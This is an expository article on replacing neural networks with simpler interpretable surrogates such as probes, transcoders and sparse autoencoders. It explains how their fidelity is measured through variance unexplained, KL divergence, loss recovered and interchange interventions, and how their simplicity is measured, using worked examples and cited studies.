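# Replacing neural networks with interpretable surrogates: the tradeoff between fidelity and simplicity

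## What it means to replace a network with a simpler stand-in

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs. In many of its methods, a researcher builds a simpler model, the *surrogate*, that behaves roughly like the *original network*, and studies the surrogate instead. The surrogate might be a small decision tree, a straight line or a short list of named features. It almost always gets something wrong, and what anyone can learn from it depends on how much it gets wrong and where. Engineers use "surrogate" differently, to mean a fast emulator of a slow simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that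 these emulators are often opaque themselves.

### What a network computes

Take a network that scores loan applications. Its input is a list of numbers such as income, debt and age. The first layer consists of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear rule. One common rule, ReLU, replaces any negative total with zero. In symbols the layer computes

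h = ReLU(Wx + b)

where x is the input, W the table of weights and b the constants. The vector h is the layer's *activation*. The second layer does the same to h with weights of its own, and so on until the last layer produces the output, here a probability of default. Without the nonlinear rule the whole stack would collapse into one weighted sum, and there would be little left to explain.

Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps so that the network's outputs on example data move closer to the desired ones. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so the trained network comes without an explanation of how it works.

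A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes how each layer updates that vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from the current and earlier tokens. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of the loan-scoring kind, processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector, so a researcher can replace one MLP with something else and keep the rest of the model running. Researchers call the vector that the layers update the "residual stream", which is unrelated to the residual that a surrogate leaves unexplained.

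Anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation on every input, which is far more than a neuroscientist can get from a brain. But the activations are hard to interpret. Single neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual suspected reason, which is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept across many of them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) observes that even a weighted sum stops being readable once hundreds or thousands of terms contribute to it.

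People also want a readable version for practical reasons, such as finding faults that an accuracy score doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. A simple local explanation showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", artefacts of the message headers that would be useless on any other text. The same paper also states a difficulty that recurs throughout the subject. An explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, which nobody could read.

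### Four things a surrogate can replace

The most ambitious surrogate replaces the network's entire input-output function. This work dates back at least to TREPAN, a tree-extraction algorithm that Craven and Shavlik published in 1995. Such a surrogate is appealing, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), because a user can reason with it directly instead of querying the network. It should match the network, even where the network differs from the world it was trained on. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks trained on regression tasks and found that a surrogate can match a network closely yet lose the predictive gains that made the network better than simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates did substantially worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

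A more modest aim is to replace the function only near one input. Suppose a network predicts that a patient has flu. A local surrogate might give positive weight to sneezing and headache and negative weight to the absence of fatigue. These weights are meant to hold only for this patient's record and slight variations on it. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that features that matter locally may not matter globally, and vice versa.

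Researchers can also replace one internal component rather than the whole network. Dunefsky and colleagues do this for an MLP with a transcoder, which receives the same input vector as the MLP and is trained to produce the same output vector. The transcoder uses a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name.

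The last target, the reading of a single property from an activation, is even narrower. A *linear probe* computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is an activation, W and b are numbers the researcher fits, and g turns the resulting score into a prediction. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that classifies statements as true or false from the layer-12 activations of Llama-3-8B, a small language model, with 94% accuracy on unambiguous examples. Probes fit the word "surrogate" a little awkwardly because their labels come from the researcher and they don't imitate any output of the network. This probe stands in for whatever the network might do with the activation to tell true from false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that probing alone cannot settle whether the network does any such thing.

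### Misfit plus a price on complexity

Different as these targets are, researchers fit the surrogates in much the same way. They choose the surrogate g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

misfit(f, g) + λ · complexity(g)

Here f is the original (a network, or a part of one), and λ, which the researcher sets, is how much extra misfit to accept for each unit of complexity removed. At λ = 0, simplicity has no effect on the fit. At a very high λ, the surrogate shrinks to something trivial, such as a constant. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives this tradeoff as the general design goal, with tree depth, the number of rules or the number of active concepts as possible measures of complexity.

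For a transcoder, the misfit is the squared distance between its output and the MLP's, and the complexity term is the sum of its feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Dunefsky and colleagues trained several transcoders on each model with different values of λ to see how much fidelity they lost at each level of sparsity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of words the surrogate could use, which is equivalent to a penalty of zero up to the cap and infinity beyond it. A linear probe may have no explicit penalty, because the researcher has already imposed simplicity by allowing only linear maps.

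### Questions, admissible surrogates, discrepancy

"Misfit" hides some decisions. Misfit on which inputs? Measured how? The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes them explicit. (The title refers to a neuroscience demonstration in which a standard analysis found brain regions predictive of social emotions in a dead fish.) It treats every explanation as a surrogate that has to answer questions about the network, and asks the researcher to specify:

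- a distribution of questions, μ. A question can be observational ("what does the network output on this input?") or interventional ("what would it output if someone forced this activation to a given value?"), and μ fixes how much each one counts.
- a class of admissible surrogates, E, such as linear maps, trees up to a certain depth, or subgraphs of the network.
- a measure of discrepancy, D, between the network's answer and the surrogate's.

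The risk of a surrogate is then its average discrepancy over questions drawn from μ. The *residual risk* is the lowest risk that any member of E can reach. If it is high, the class is unsuitable, and more data or a better fitting procedure will not help. A particular surrogate can do worse than the residual risk because the researcher had too few samples or the optimiser stopped short, so a poor fit alone does not show that the class is unsuitable. Enlarging E never raises the residual risk, and once E includes the original network the residual risk is zero, but using the network as its own surrogate simplifies nothing.

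Existing methods are easy to describe in this scheme. For a linear probe, the questions concern activations on ordinary inputs, the class is linear maps and the discrepancy is classification error. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) had already shown something similar for local explanations in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, where they proved that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the network around one input and differ only in the neighbourhood they sample and the loss they minimise. Some methods match the network's values, while others match its gradients, the rates at which the output changes as the inputs change.

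Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Each class of surrogates has a minimum worst-case error over all inputs, which no surrogate in the class can go below. However well an explanation from the class fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least that large. Asking for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood therefore makes no sense, unless the original already belongs to the simple class. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws the broader conclusion that no choice of μ, E and D is correct apart from a purpose, but that once they are chosen, which surrogate is best is a matter of fact.

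### A straight line fitted to a cubic

An example that can be worked out by hand shows how much the result depends on these choices. The original is f(x) = x³, with x uniform between −1 and 1. The admissible surrogates are straight lines, and the discrepancy is squared error.

By symmetry, the best line passes through the origin, so we only need to find its slope b. The average of (x³ − bx)² is smallest when b equals the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x². For uniform x, those averages are 1/5 and 1/3, so b = 0.6.

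The variance of x³ is 1/7, or about 0.143. The line explains 0.6² × 1/3 = 0.12 of it. The remaining variance, about 0.023, is the residual risk, and no other straight line has a lower one. Dividing the residual risk by the total variance gives the *fraction of variance unexplained*, 0.16. R², the fraction explained, is 0.84.

The penalty determines whether the procedure selects a line. Suppose the researcher admits polynomials of any degree, measures misfit as the fraction of variance unexplained, and adds a penalty of λ per degree. A constant scores 1, the line scores 0.16 + λ, and the exact cubic scores 3λ. A quadratic is never the best choice, because the squared term doesn't improve the fit to a function with this symmetry. The line is the best choice for any λ between 0.08 and 0.84. Below that range the procedure returns the original function, and above it the procedure returns a constant.

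With an R² of 0.84, the line predicts values across the range fairly well, but it misrepresents how sensitive the function is to x. The true slope of x³ is 3x², which is zero at the centre, while the line has the same nonzero slope everywhere.

| x | x³ | Line's value | True slope | Line's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
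| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |

When the input moves from 0 to 0.1, the line predicts sixty times the change that actually occurs. Someone who read the slope as "how much this input matters" would greatly overestimate the input's effect near the centre and underestimate it at the edges, where the true slope is five times the line's. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies this kind of error as a mismatch between the quantity measured, in this case the values, and the claim made, which was about slopes.

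If the researcher had matched slopes instead, with the same inputs and the same class of lines, the best slope would have been the average of 3x², which is 1. The line with slope 1 has an R² of only 0.47 as a predictor of values. Each line is the best available under the discrepancy used to choose it, but mediocre under the other. Even the slope-matching line captures none of the variation in slope, because a straight line has a constant slope.

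The choice of inputs matters as much. When x is uniform between 0 and 1, the best line for the same cubic has a slope of 0.9, again with an R² of 0.84. Two researchers could study the same function, report the same quality of fit and disagree by half about the effect of x, without either making a mistake. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that the best linear coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs exactly when the underlying function is nonlinear. Newey (2007), in lecture notes on econometrics, concludes that such coefficients do not give the effect of changing x.

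Buja and colleagues also split the residual of a linear fit into random noise and nonlinearity. The cubic has no noise, and neither does a network that always gives the same output for the same input. In both cases, the residual is entirely structure that the surrogate missed. That structure can be hard to spot. Here the residual is x³ − 0.6x, which has exactly zero correlation with x even though x determines it completely.

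## How the unexplained residual is measured

The cubic had one output, so its residual could only appear there. A surrogate for part of a language model can cause errors both in the activations it produces and in the predictions that the rest of the model makes from them. A large error in the activations sometimes hardly affects the predictions, while a small one can make them much worse.

### Variance unexplained in the activations

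Much of the evidence on measurement comes from *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An SAE rebuilds an activation from a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. It resembles a transcoder, except that its target is the same vector it receives. For an activation x, its reconstruction x̂ and the average activation x̄, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

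A surrogate that always predicts the average activation has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 1. FVU takes little compute because it doesn't require running the rest of the network. But it weights each direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it, which may not match how much the network depends on that direction.

In many language models a single direction accounts for most of the variance. The cause is a handful of "massive activations", unusually large values that occur in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along one direction in the middle layers of ten models. Call that share w. SAEs reproduce this direction almost perfectly, so practically all of their error falls in the remaining variance, and

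FVU outside the dominant direction ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The score based on total variance therefore understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890. Removing the dominant direction and recomputing the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) corrects this. For Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs, Delisle and Tan put the factor at about 2.1.

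The same denominator makes R² hard to compare between models. A research log titled *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* describes SAEs with eight active features in two models of the Pythia family. R² was 0.81 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one, yet replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the smaller model's prediction loss by 66% and the larger one's by 76%. Activations in the larger model had about 18 times the variance, which made a sizeable error look small. The confidence intervals for the two losses overlap, and too little training probably explains part of the result. With SAEs that had 32 active features and were trained for ten times as long, the larger model did better.

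A surrogate with a poor FVU can also have little effect on the model's loss. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), an SAE at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B explained only 16.5% of the variance, but substituting it raised the loss by just 1.1%.

### Agreement on the top answer

For a classifier, the obvious output measure is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original network give the same top answer. This share must be compared with a baseline. If the loan-scoring network approves 95% of applicants, a trivial surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time. A surrogate with 97% agreement therefore removes only two of the trivial surrogate's five percentage points of disagreement.

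*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a high agreement rate can be. The paper studies circuits, which are small subnetworks proposed as explanations of a model's behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by *ablating* the rest of the network, which means replacing its activations with zeros, averages or values from another input. In one task, GPT-2 small has to continue sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a ring to" with one of the two names. It chose the wrong name on 225 of 26,000 test prompts. A rule that always gives the correct name would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts but explain none of its mistakes.

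Zhang and colleagues computed agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. With the rest of the network replaced by averages, four circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors. One of them, which earlier researchers had assembled by hand, reproduced 99.5% of the correct answers and 15.2% of the errors. At the model's error rate of 225 in 26,000, its overall agreement is 98.8%, slightly less than a rule that always gives the correct answer would get. Its conventional score, which compares the average margin between the two names in the circuit and in the model, was 0.956 out of 1.

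Top-answer agreement also does not measure confidence. A surrogate that gives an answer 51% probability counts as matching a network that gives the same answer 99%, but two models that rank nearly tied answers differently count as disagreeing completely. Some of the missing errors are such near-ties. When Zhang and colleagues compared only prompts on which the model had similar margins, several gaps on multiple-choice science questions shrank, but the gap on the names task remained.

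### KL divergence between outputs

KL divergence compares all of the probabilities. If the original network gives answer i probability pᵢ and the surrogate gives it qᵢ, then

KL = sum over i of pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the original network assigns two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the surrogate assigns them 60% and 40%. Their top answers agree, but the KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It would be zero only if the probabilities were identical.

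KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Usually it is the original network's, so the penalty is heavy when the surrogate gives almost no probability to an answer that is likely under the original. Errors on rare answers add little, even when those answers are important. If the original gives an answer a 1% chance and the surrogate gives it 0.01%, the difference adds less than 0.05 nats.

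KL has no upper limit, so a value of 0.23 is hard to judge on its own. One solution is to divide it by the KL that zero-ablation causes. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines the score as 1 − KL(original, surrogate) / KL(original, zero-ablated model), which equals 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that does no better than zero-ablation.

KL divergence and FVU can rank the same surrogates in opposite orders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared transcoders with a cruder surrogate that keeps only an MLP's most active neurons and applies a trained linear correction. The cruder surrogate had lower KL divergence but much higher FVU. Adding further terms to the correction reduced FVU without improving KL, so some reductions in FVU have no bearing on the model's predictions.

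A good KL score doesn't show that the surrogate's parts mean anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose feature directions started random and could move only slightly during training. These SAEs came close to fully trained SAEs of a standard type on KL and loss, and sometimes beat them.

### Cross-entropy loss recovered

Researchers usually score a language model by its cross-entropy loss, which is the average over real text of −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. To test a surrogate, they substitute its output for the original component's and measure how much the loss rises. This compares the model's predictions with the text rather than with the original model's predictions, so improvements on some tokens can cancel damage on others. A surrogate could match the original loss and still change the prediction on every token. The KL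 divergence between the original and modified models' predictions avoids this cancellation because it is never negative on any token.

A raw rise in loss is hard to judge, and many papers rescale it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the standard formula, which is equivalent to

loss recovered = (ablated loss − surrogate loss) / (ablated loss − clean loss)

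Take a model whose clean loss is 2.0 and whose loss with the surrogate in place is 2.4. The score depends heavily on how the researcher ablates:

| Baseline | Loss under ablation | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation set to zero | 10 | (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.0) | 95% |
| Activation set to its mean | 4 | (4 − 2.4) / (4 − 2.0) | 80% |

The surrogate is the same in both rows, and it multiplies the probability of the correct next token by a geometric mean of about 0.67. Setting the activation to zero gives the later layers a vector unlike any they received in training, and the loss rises sharply. Setting it to the mean removes the information about this particular input but leaves a vector more like those in training.

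Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) warned in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that with the zero baseline, even very poor explanations can score highly when the surrogate replaces the residual stream. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed about a token, whereas zeroing a single MLP removes only what that MLP would have added, so a score of 95% for one is not comparable with 95% for the other. The zero baseline is still used, for instance in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026). Other definitions have similar names. The research log on the Pythia models uses 2 − (surrogate loss / clean loss), which involves no ablation. In the example this also gives 80%, but the agreement with the second row is a coincidence.

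### Pretraining compute recovered

Gao and colleagues proposed a different measure, the amount of compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. The resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the zero-ablation scale.

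The two figures are so far apart because a model's loss drops quickly early in training and very slowly later. A small gap near the end corresponds to a great deal of computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give the numbers for a small language model with a loss of 2.71, whose weights they had broken down into simple parts. They read the equivalent compute off the model's own training curve:

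| Loss with the surrogate | Rise in loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

This measure is much harder to inflate than loss recovered, and it expresses the drop in performance in terms that a developer would care about. But it requires the original model's training curve or a good estimate of it, which outsiders often lack. Bushnaq and colleagues add that comparisons between models assume the developers used compute about equally efficiently. They knew of only one other method with a published figure, the GPT-4 SAE. The percentage is still an average loss on another scale, not the share of the network that the surrogate explains, and a surrogate with the same loss as a half-trained model may make different mistakes.

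### Interchange-intervention accuracy

All of the output measures so far can be perfect for a surrogate that reaches its answers by a different route. Interchange interventions test the route, at least in part. Suppose the surrogate is a small algorithm for adding three numbers, which first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The researcher also has to say which of the network's activations are supposed to hold S. The test then goes as follows:

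1. Run the network on a source input, 4 + 5 + 6, and record those activations.
2. Run it on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, but overwrite the same activations with the recorded ones.
3. Make the matching change in the algorithm. S becomes 9, so the algorithm's answer is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Check whether the network also answers 12.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the surrogate give the same answer. A network that adds numbers in a different order from the surrogate would fail many of these interventions, even if it got every sum right without them.

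The choice of trials affects the score here too. In an example from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the surrogate has to pass on all 16 ordered pairs of four inputs. Four of these pair an input with itself, so the swap changes nothing and any network that answers correctly without a swap passes. More generally, a trial is informative only if the swap should change the answer.

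*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to try. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats that choice as part of the claim. Swapping each internal variable with probability 0.1 measures fidelity under mild disturbances, while a probability of 0.5 measures it under severe ones, and neither score can replace the other. Asiaee also asks for confidence intervals. With n independent trials, the measured accuracy is within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the true accuracy with 95% confidence, which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 trials. This guarantee doesn't hold if the researcher checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good.

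Even a high score needs to be compared with the score for a null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which methods of this family found explanations for networks with random weights.

### One layer, clean inputs, or errors passed forward

A researcher who has fitted a surrogate to every MLP in a model can test the surrogates in three ways, which Bushnaq and colleagues call single-layer, clean-input and error-propagating. The single-layer test replaces one MLP and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The other two tests replace every MLP. In the clean-input test, each surrogate receives the input that its MLP would have received in the unmodified model. In the error-propagating test, each surrogate receives what the earlier surrogates produced, including their errors.

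Suppose a toy network's first layer doubles its input x and its second layer triples the result, so the output is 6x. If the first layer's surrogate multiplies by 1.5 and the second's by 4, the two together also output 6x, so the residual is zero when they are tested together but not when each is tested alone.

| Test | Output |
|---|---|
| Original network | 6x |
| Only the first layer replaced | 4.5x |
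| Only the second layer replaced | 8x |
| Both replaced, clean inputs | 8x |
| Both replaced, errors passed forward | 6x |

Neither surrogate computes its layer's function, but their errors cancel, so the last row alone shows no error. If each surrogate matched its layer exactly on every input, no errors would pass forward and all the tests would give 6x. If the surrogates are accurate only on typical inputs, an error in an earlier one can give a later one inputs it was never fitted to.

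Bushnaq and colleagues found both problems in a four-layer language model. They trained transcoders to reproduce the model's output under one test and then evaluated them under another. Transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by as little as 0.18 in the clean-input test, but by 2.9 to 3.5 once errors could pass forward. Those trained with errors passing forward raised it by 0.32 in their own test and by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs, so they had learned to compensate for one another, like the surrogates in the toy network. Transcoders trained separately raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when one layer was replaced and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were. Results varied less for the parts the researchers had taken from the model's own weights, which raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every test.

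A single-layer result is thus a poor forecast of what happens when the whole set goes in. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measure the discrepancy directly, as the rise in loss from replacing several layers together minus the sum of the rises from replacing each alone. They also trained SAEs to reconstruct only the part of a layer that a linear map from an earlier layer could not predict. Across four layers of Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones at every sparsity level, but they preserved the model's loss better on clean inputs. With errors passing forward, they were better only when at least 160 features were active. A paper that reports just one of these tests could reach either verdict. (Replacement models that carry error terms have two further scores, replacement and completeness, for how much of an explanation runs through features rather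 than through the error terms.)

### Worst cases and averages

Every measure so far is an average over inputs. Worst-case measures instead use the largest discrepancy or a high percentile, such as the value that only 1% of inputs exceed. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calculates how many samples it takes to bound a percentile. To bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, a researcher can draw 1,049 inputs and take the 99.5th percentile of the sample. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence by a similar method takes about 31,000 inputs.

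Random sampling does not reach the largest error, so researchers search for it, and the result depends on how long they search. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to switch off parts of their model that were supposedly irrelevant to the input. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320 steps. They doubt that a good surrogate should withstand every such attack, so it is hard to say what worst-case error would be acceptable.

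A small error on every input and a large error on a few can have the same average. A surrogate with a KL divergence of 0.01 on every input has the same mean as one that is exact on 999 of every 1,000 inputs and has a divergence of 10 on the remaining one. If the inputs with large errors have something in common, the second surrogate is missing a piece of the network's mechanism.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found hints of this in the handmade circuit for the names task. Over a million pairs of prompts and ablation inputs, its mean KL divergence from GPT-2 small was 5.15 and its maximum 14.64. Their ablations were harsher than the ones the circuit's discoverers had used, which partly accounts for the high mean. But the worst cases often involved romantic objects, a kiss or a necklace, and the two researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in such contexts.

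The same circuit also shows that repairing a concentrated error can barely change an average. Zhang and colleagues restored 63 of the components the circuit leaves out, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. On the 26,000 test prompts, the circuit then reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on the prompts that the model gets right fell by 0.41 percentage points. Overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 percentage points because the model's errors are so rare.

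## How simplicity is measured, and how simple a faithful surrogate can be

Simplicity is at least as hard to measure as fidelity. Researchers count a surrogate's parts, the steps it takes to run, or the bits it takes to write down. Some test whether people can predict the surrogate's output. Which of two surrogates is simpler can depend on the measure.

### Counting parts and steps

Researchers usually measure the simplicity of a linear model by its number of nonzero coefficients, and that of a decision tree by its depth or number of leaves. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* treats such counts as practical proxies for transparency. But a tree can have thousands of nodes and still reach each prediction in a few tests. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) therefore separates the size of a model from the computation needed for one prediction.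 It also argues that no class of models is inherently simple, since a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

*Beyond Sparsity* (2017) measures the computation by average path length, the average number of yes-or-no tests a tree applies to an input. During training, its method fits a tree to the network's predictions and penalises the network if the tree's paths are long, so the finished network is easier to imitate with a small tree.

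Path length, depth and leaf count can rank trees differently, for example when a balanced tree is compared with a chain of ten questions. In this chain, each of the first nine questions settles half of the inputs that reach it, and the last settles the rest.

| | Depth | Leaves | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree | 5 | 32 | 5 |
| Chain | 10 | 11 | 2.0 |

The chain is twice as deep, but it has a third of the leaves and usually gives an answer after one or two questions.

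The standard measure of simplicity for SAEs and transcoders is *L0*, the average number of features active on an input. L0 counts every feature equally, even though some use more weights than others. In the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, each token's vector has 768 numbers. An ordinary transcoder feature uses 768 weights to read that vector and 768 to write its result, or 1,536 in total. A *cross-layer* transcoder feature reads at one layer and writes to that layer and every later one, so a feature in the first layer has 3,840 weights. Ten such features have as many weights as 25 ordinary ones.

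Counting total active parameters corrects for this. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their weight-based method with both kinds of transcoder under three counts, including this one. Their method raised the loss least for a given count under all three. However, the ranking depended on the training objective, and the method's clear lead disappeared when all the methods had matching objectives.

### Can people predict the output?

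The number of parts in a model is a proxy for how well a person can follow it, and a few experiments have tested people directly. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output by hand, with boxes for their intermediate results, and then to say what the model would output after a small change to one input. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums turned into probabilities) and small neural networks, all trained on made-up data so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

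Slack and colleagues proposed measuring a model's simplicity by the number of arithmetic and logical operations it performs on an input. In one example tree, an input that passed through five levels took 17 operations, and one that passed through ten took 32. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes, and the largest neural networks were too difficult for them. But in experiments by Lage and colleagues, which Slack and colleagues cite, more complex sets of logical rules slowed the 900 participants down but had no significant effect on their accuracy.

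A person can work through a model's calculation without any idea of what the model is doing overall. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested something closer to understanding. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some participants could see its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the researchers chose apartments for which their rounded predictions were the same, apart from one unusual case, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

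The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of these four groups and in a fifth group that had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overvalued it by adding $350,000 for each bathroom.

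| Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | Two visible coefficients against the other three groups | Lower (t = −12.06, p < 0.001) |
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | Eight visible coefficients against the other three groups | Higher (t = 7.96, p < 0.001) |
| Distance between own estimate and the model's | Two visible coefficients against eight hidden ones | No significant difference (t = 0.67, p = 0.5) |
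| Same distance, for the three-bathroom apartment | Visible coefficients against hidden ones | Smaller (F = 8.81, p = 0.003) |

The small visible model was the easiest to predict, as the researchers had expected. But people who could see all eight coefficients predicted the model worse than the other groups did, including those who saw no coefficients. This comparison was not among the registered hypotheses. The last row also counts against transparency, since people who could see how the model worked stayed closer to its mistaken price.

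A second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down by a factor of ten gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and visible coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. The fourth warned half of its 800 participants about unusual apartments. Visible coefficients made people worse at correcting mistakes without the warning but had no significant effect with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients overload people with information, so they fail to notice that an apartment is unusual.

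These participants were studying the model itself, so there was no residual. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how accurate the explanation was. Its 200 participants saw line plots with a highlighted region that supposedly marked what a simulated AI had used to choose between two classes. Depending on the group, the highlighting overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's choice in 20 more rounds without feedback.

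Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some error may therefore do a reader no harm, though the data don't show how much. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The ability to predict a model is therefore partly separate from knowing how it works, even for something this simple.

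### Description length in bits

Minimising L0 favours ever larger dictionaries, because an SAE with a larger dictionary can usually reach the same fidelity with fewer active features. *Minimum description length* avoids this problem. Under this principle, the best of several equally accurate explanations is the one that takes the fewest bits to transmit.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the principle to SAEs. Imagine sending an activation to a friend who already has the dictionary. For each active feature, the message has to identify the feature, which takes log₂ D bits if the dictionary has D features, and state how active it is, which takes another B bits. The whole message therefore takes at most about

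L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

Suppose two SAEs reconstruct an activation equally well, with B = 7:

| | Active features | Dictionary size | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dictionary | 16 | 1,024 | 16 × (7 + 10) | 272 |
| Huge dictionary | 12 | 1,048,576 | 12 × (7 + 20) | 324 |

The SAE with the huge dictionary is simpler by L0 but needs a longer message. It would have to use only ten active features for its message to be the shorter of the two.

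Ayonrinde and colleagues run the same calculation for a public SAE trained on GPT-2, which has about 65 active features out of 25,000. It takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the activation's 768 numbers directly. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens is the opposite extreme, a lookup table that explains nothing. Only one entry is ever active, so L0 is 1, but identifying it takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. Adding the formula's other term, 7 bits, gives a total of 2,006. (The paper prints 13,993, which is the two terms multiplied instead of added.)

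The GPT-2 comparison favors the SAE because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the two alternatives are exact. A fair comparison holds reconstruction error constant. Ayonrinde and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits, training SAEs of many sizes to the same error. SAEs with small dictionaries and many active features learned dots and fragments, while those with huge dictionaries and few active features learned what amounted to whole digits from the training set. SAEs in between gave the shortest descriptions, and their features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

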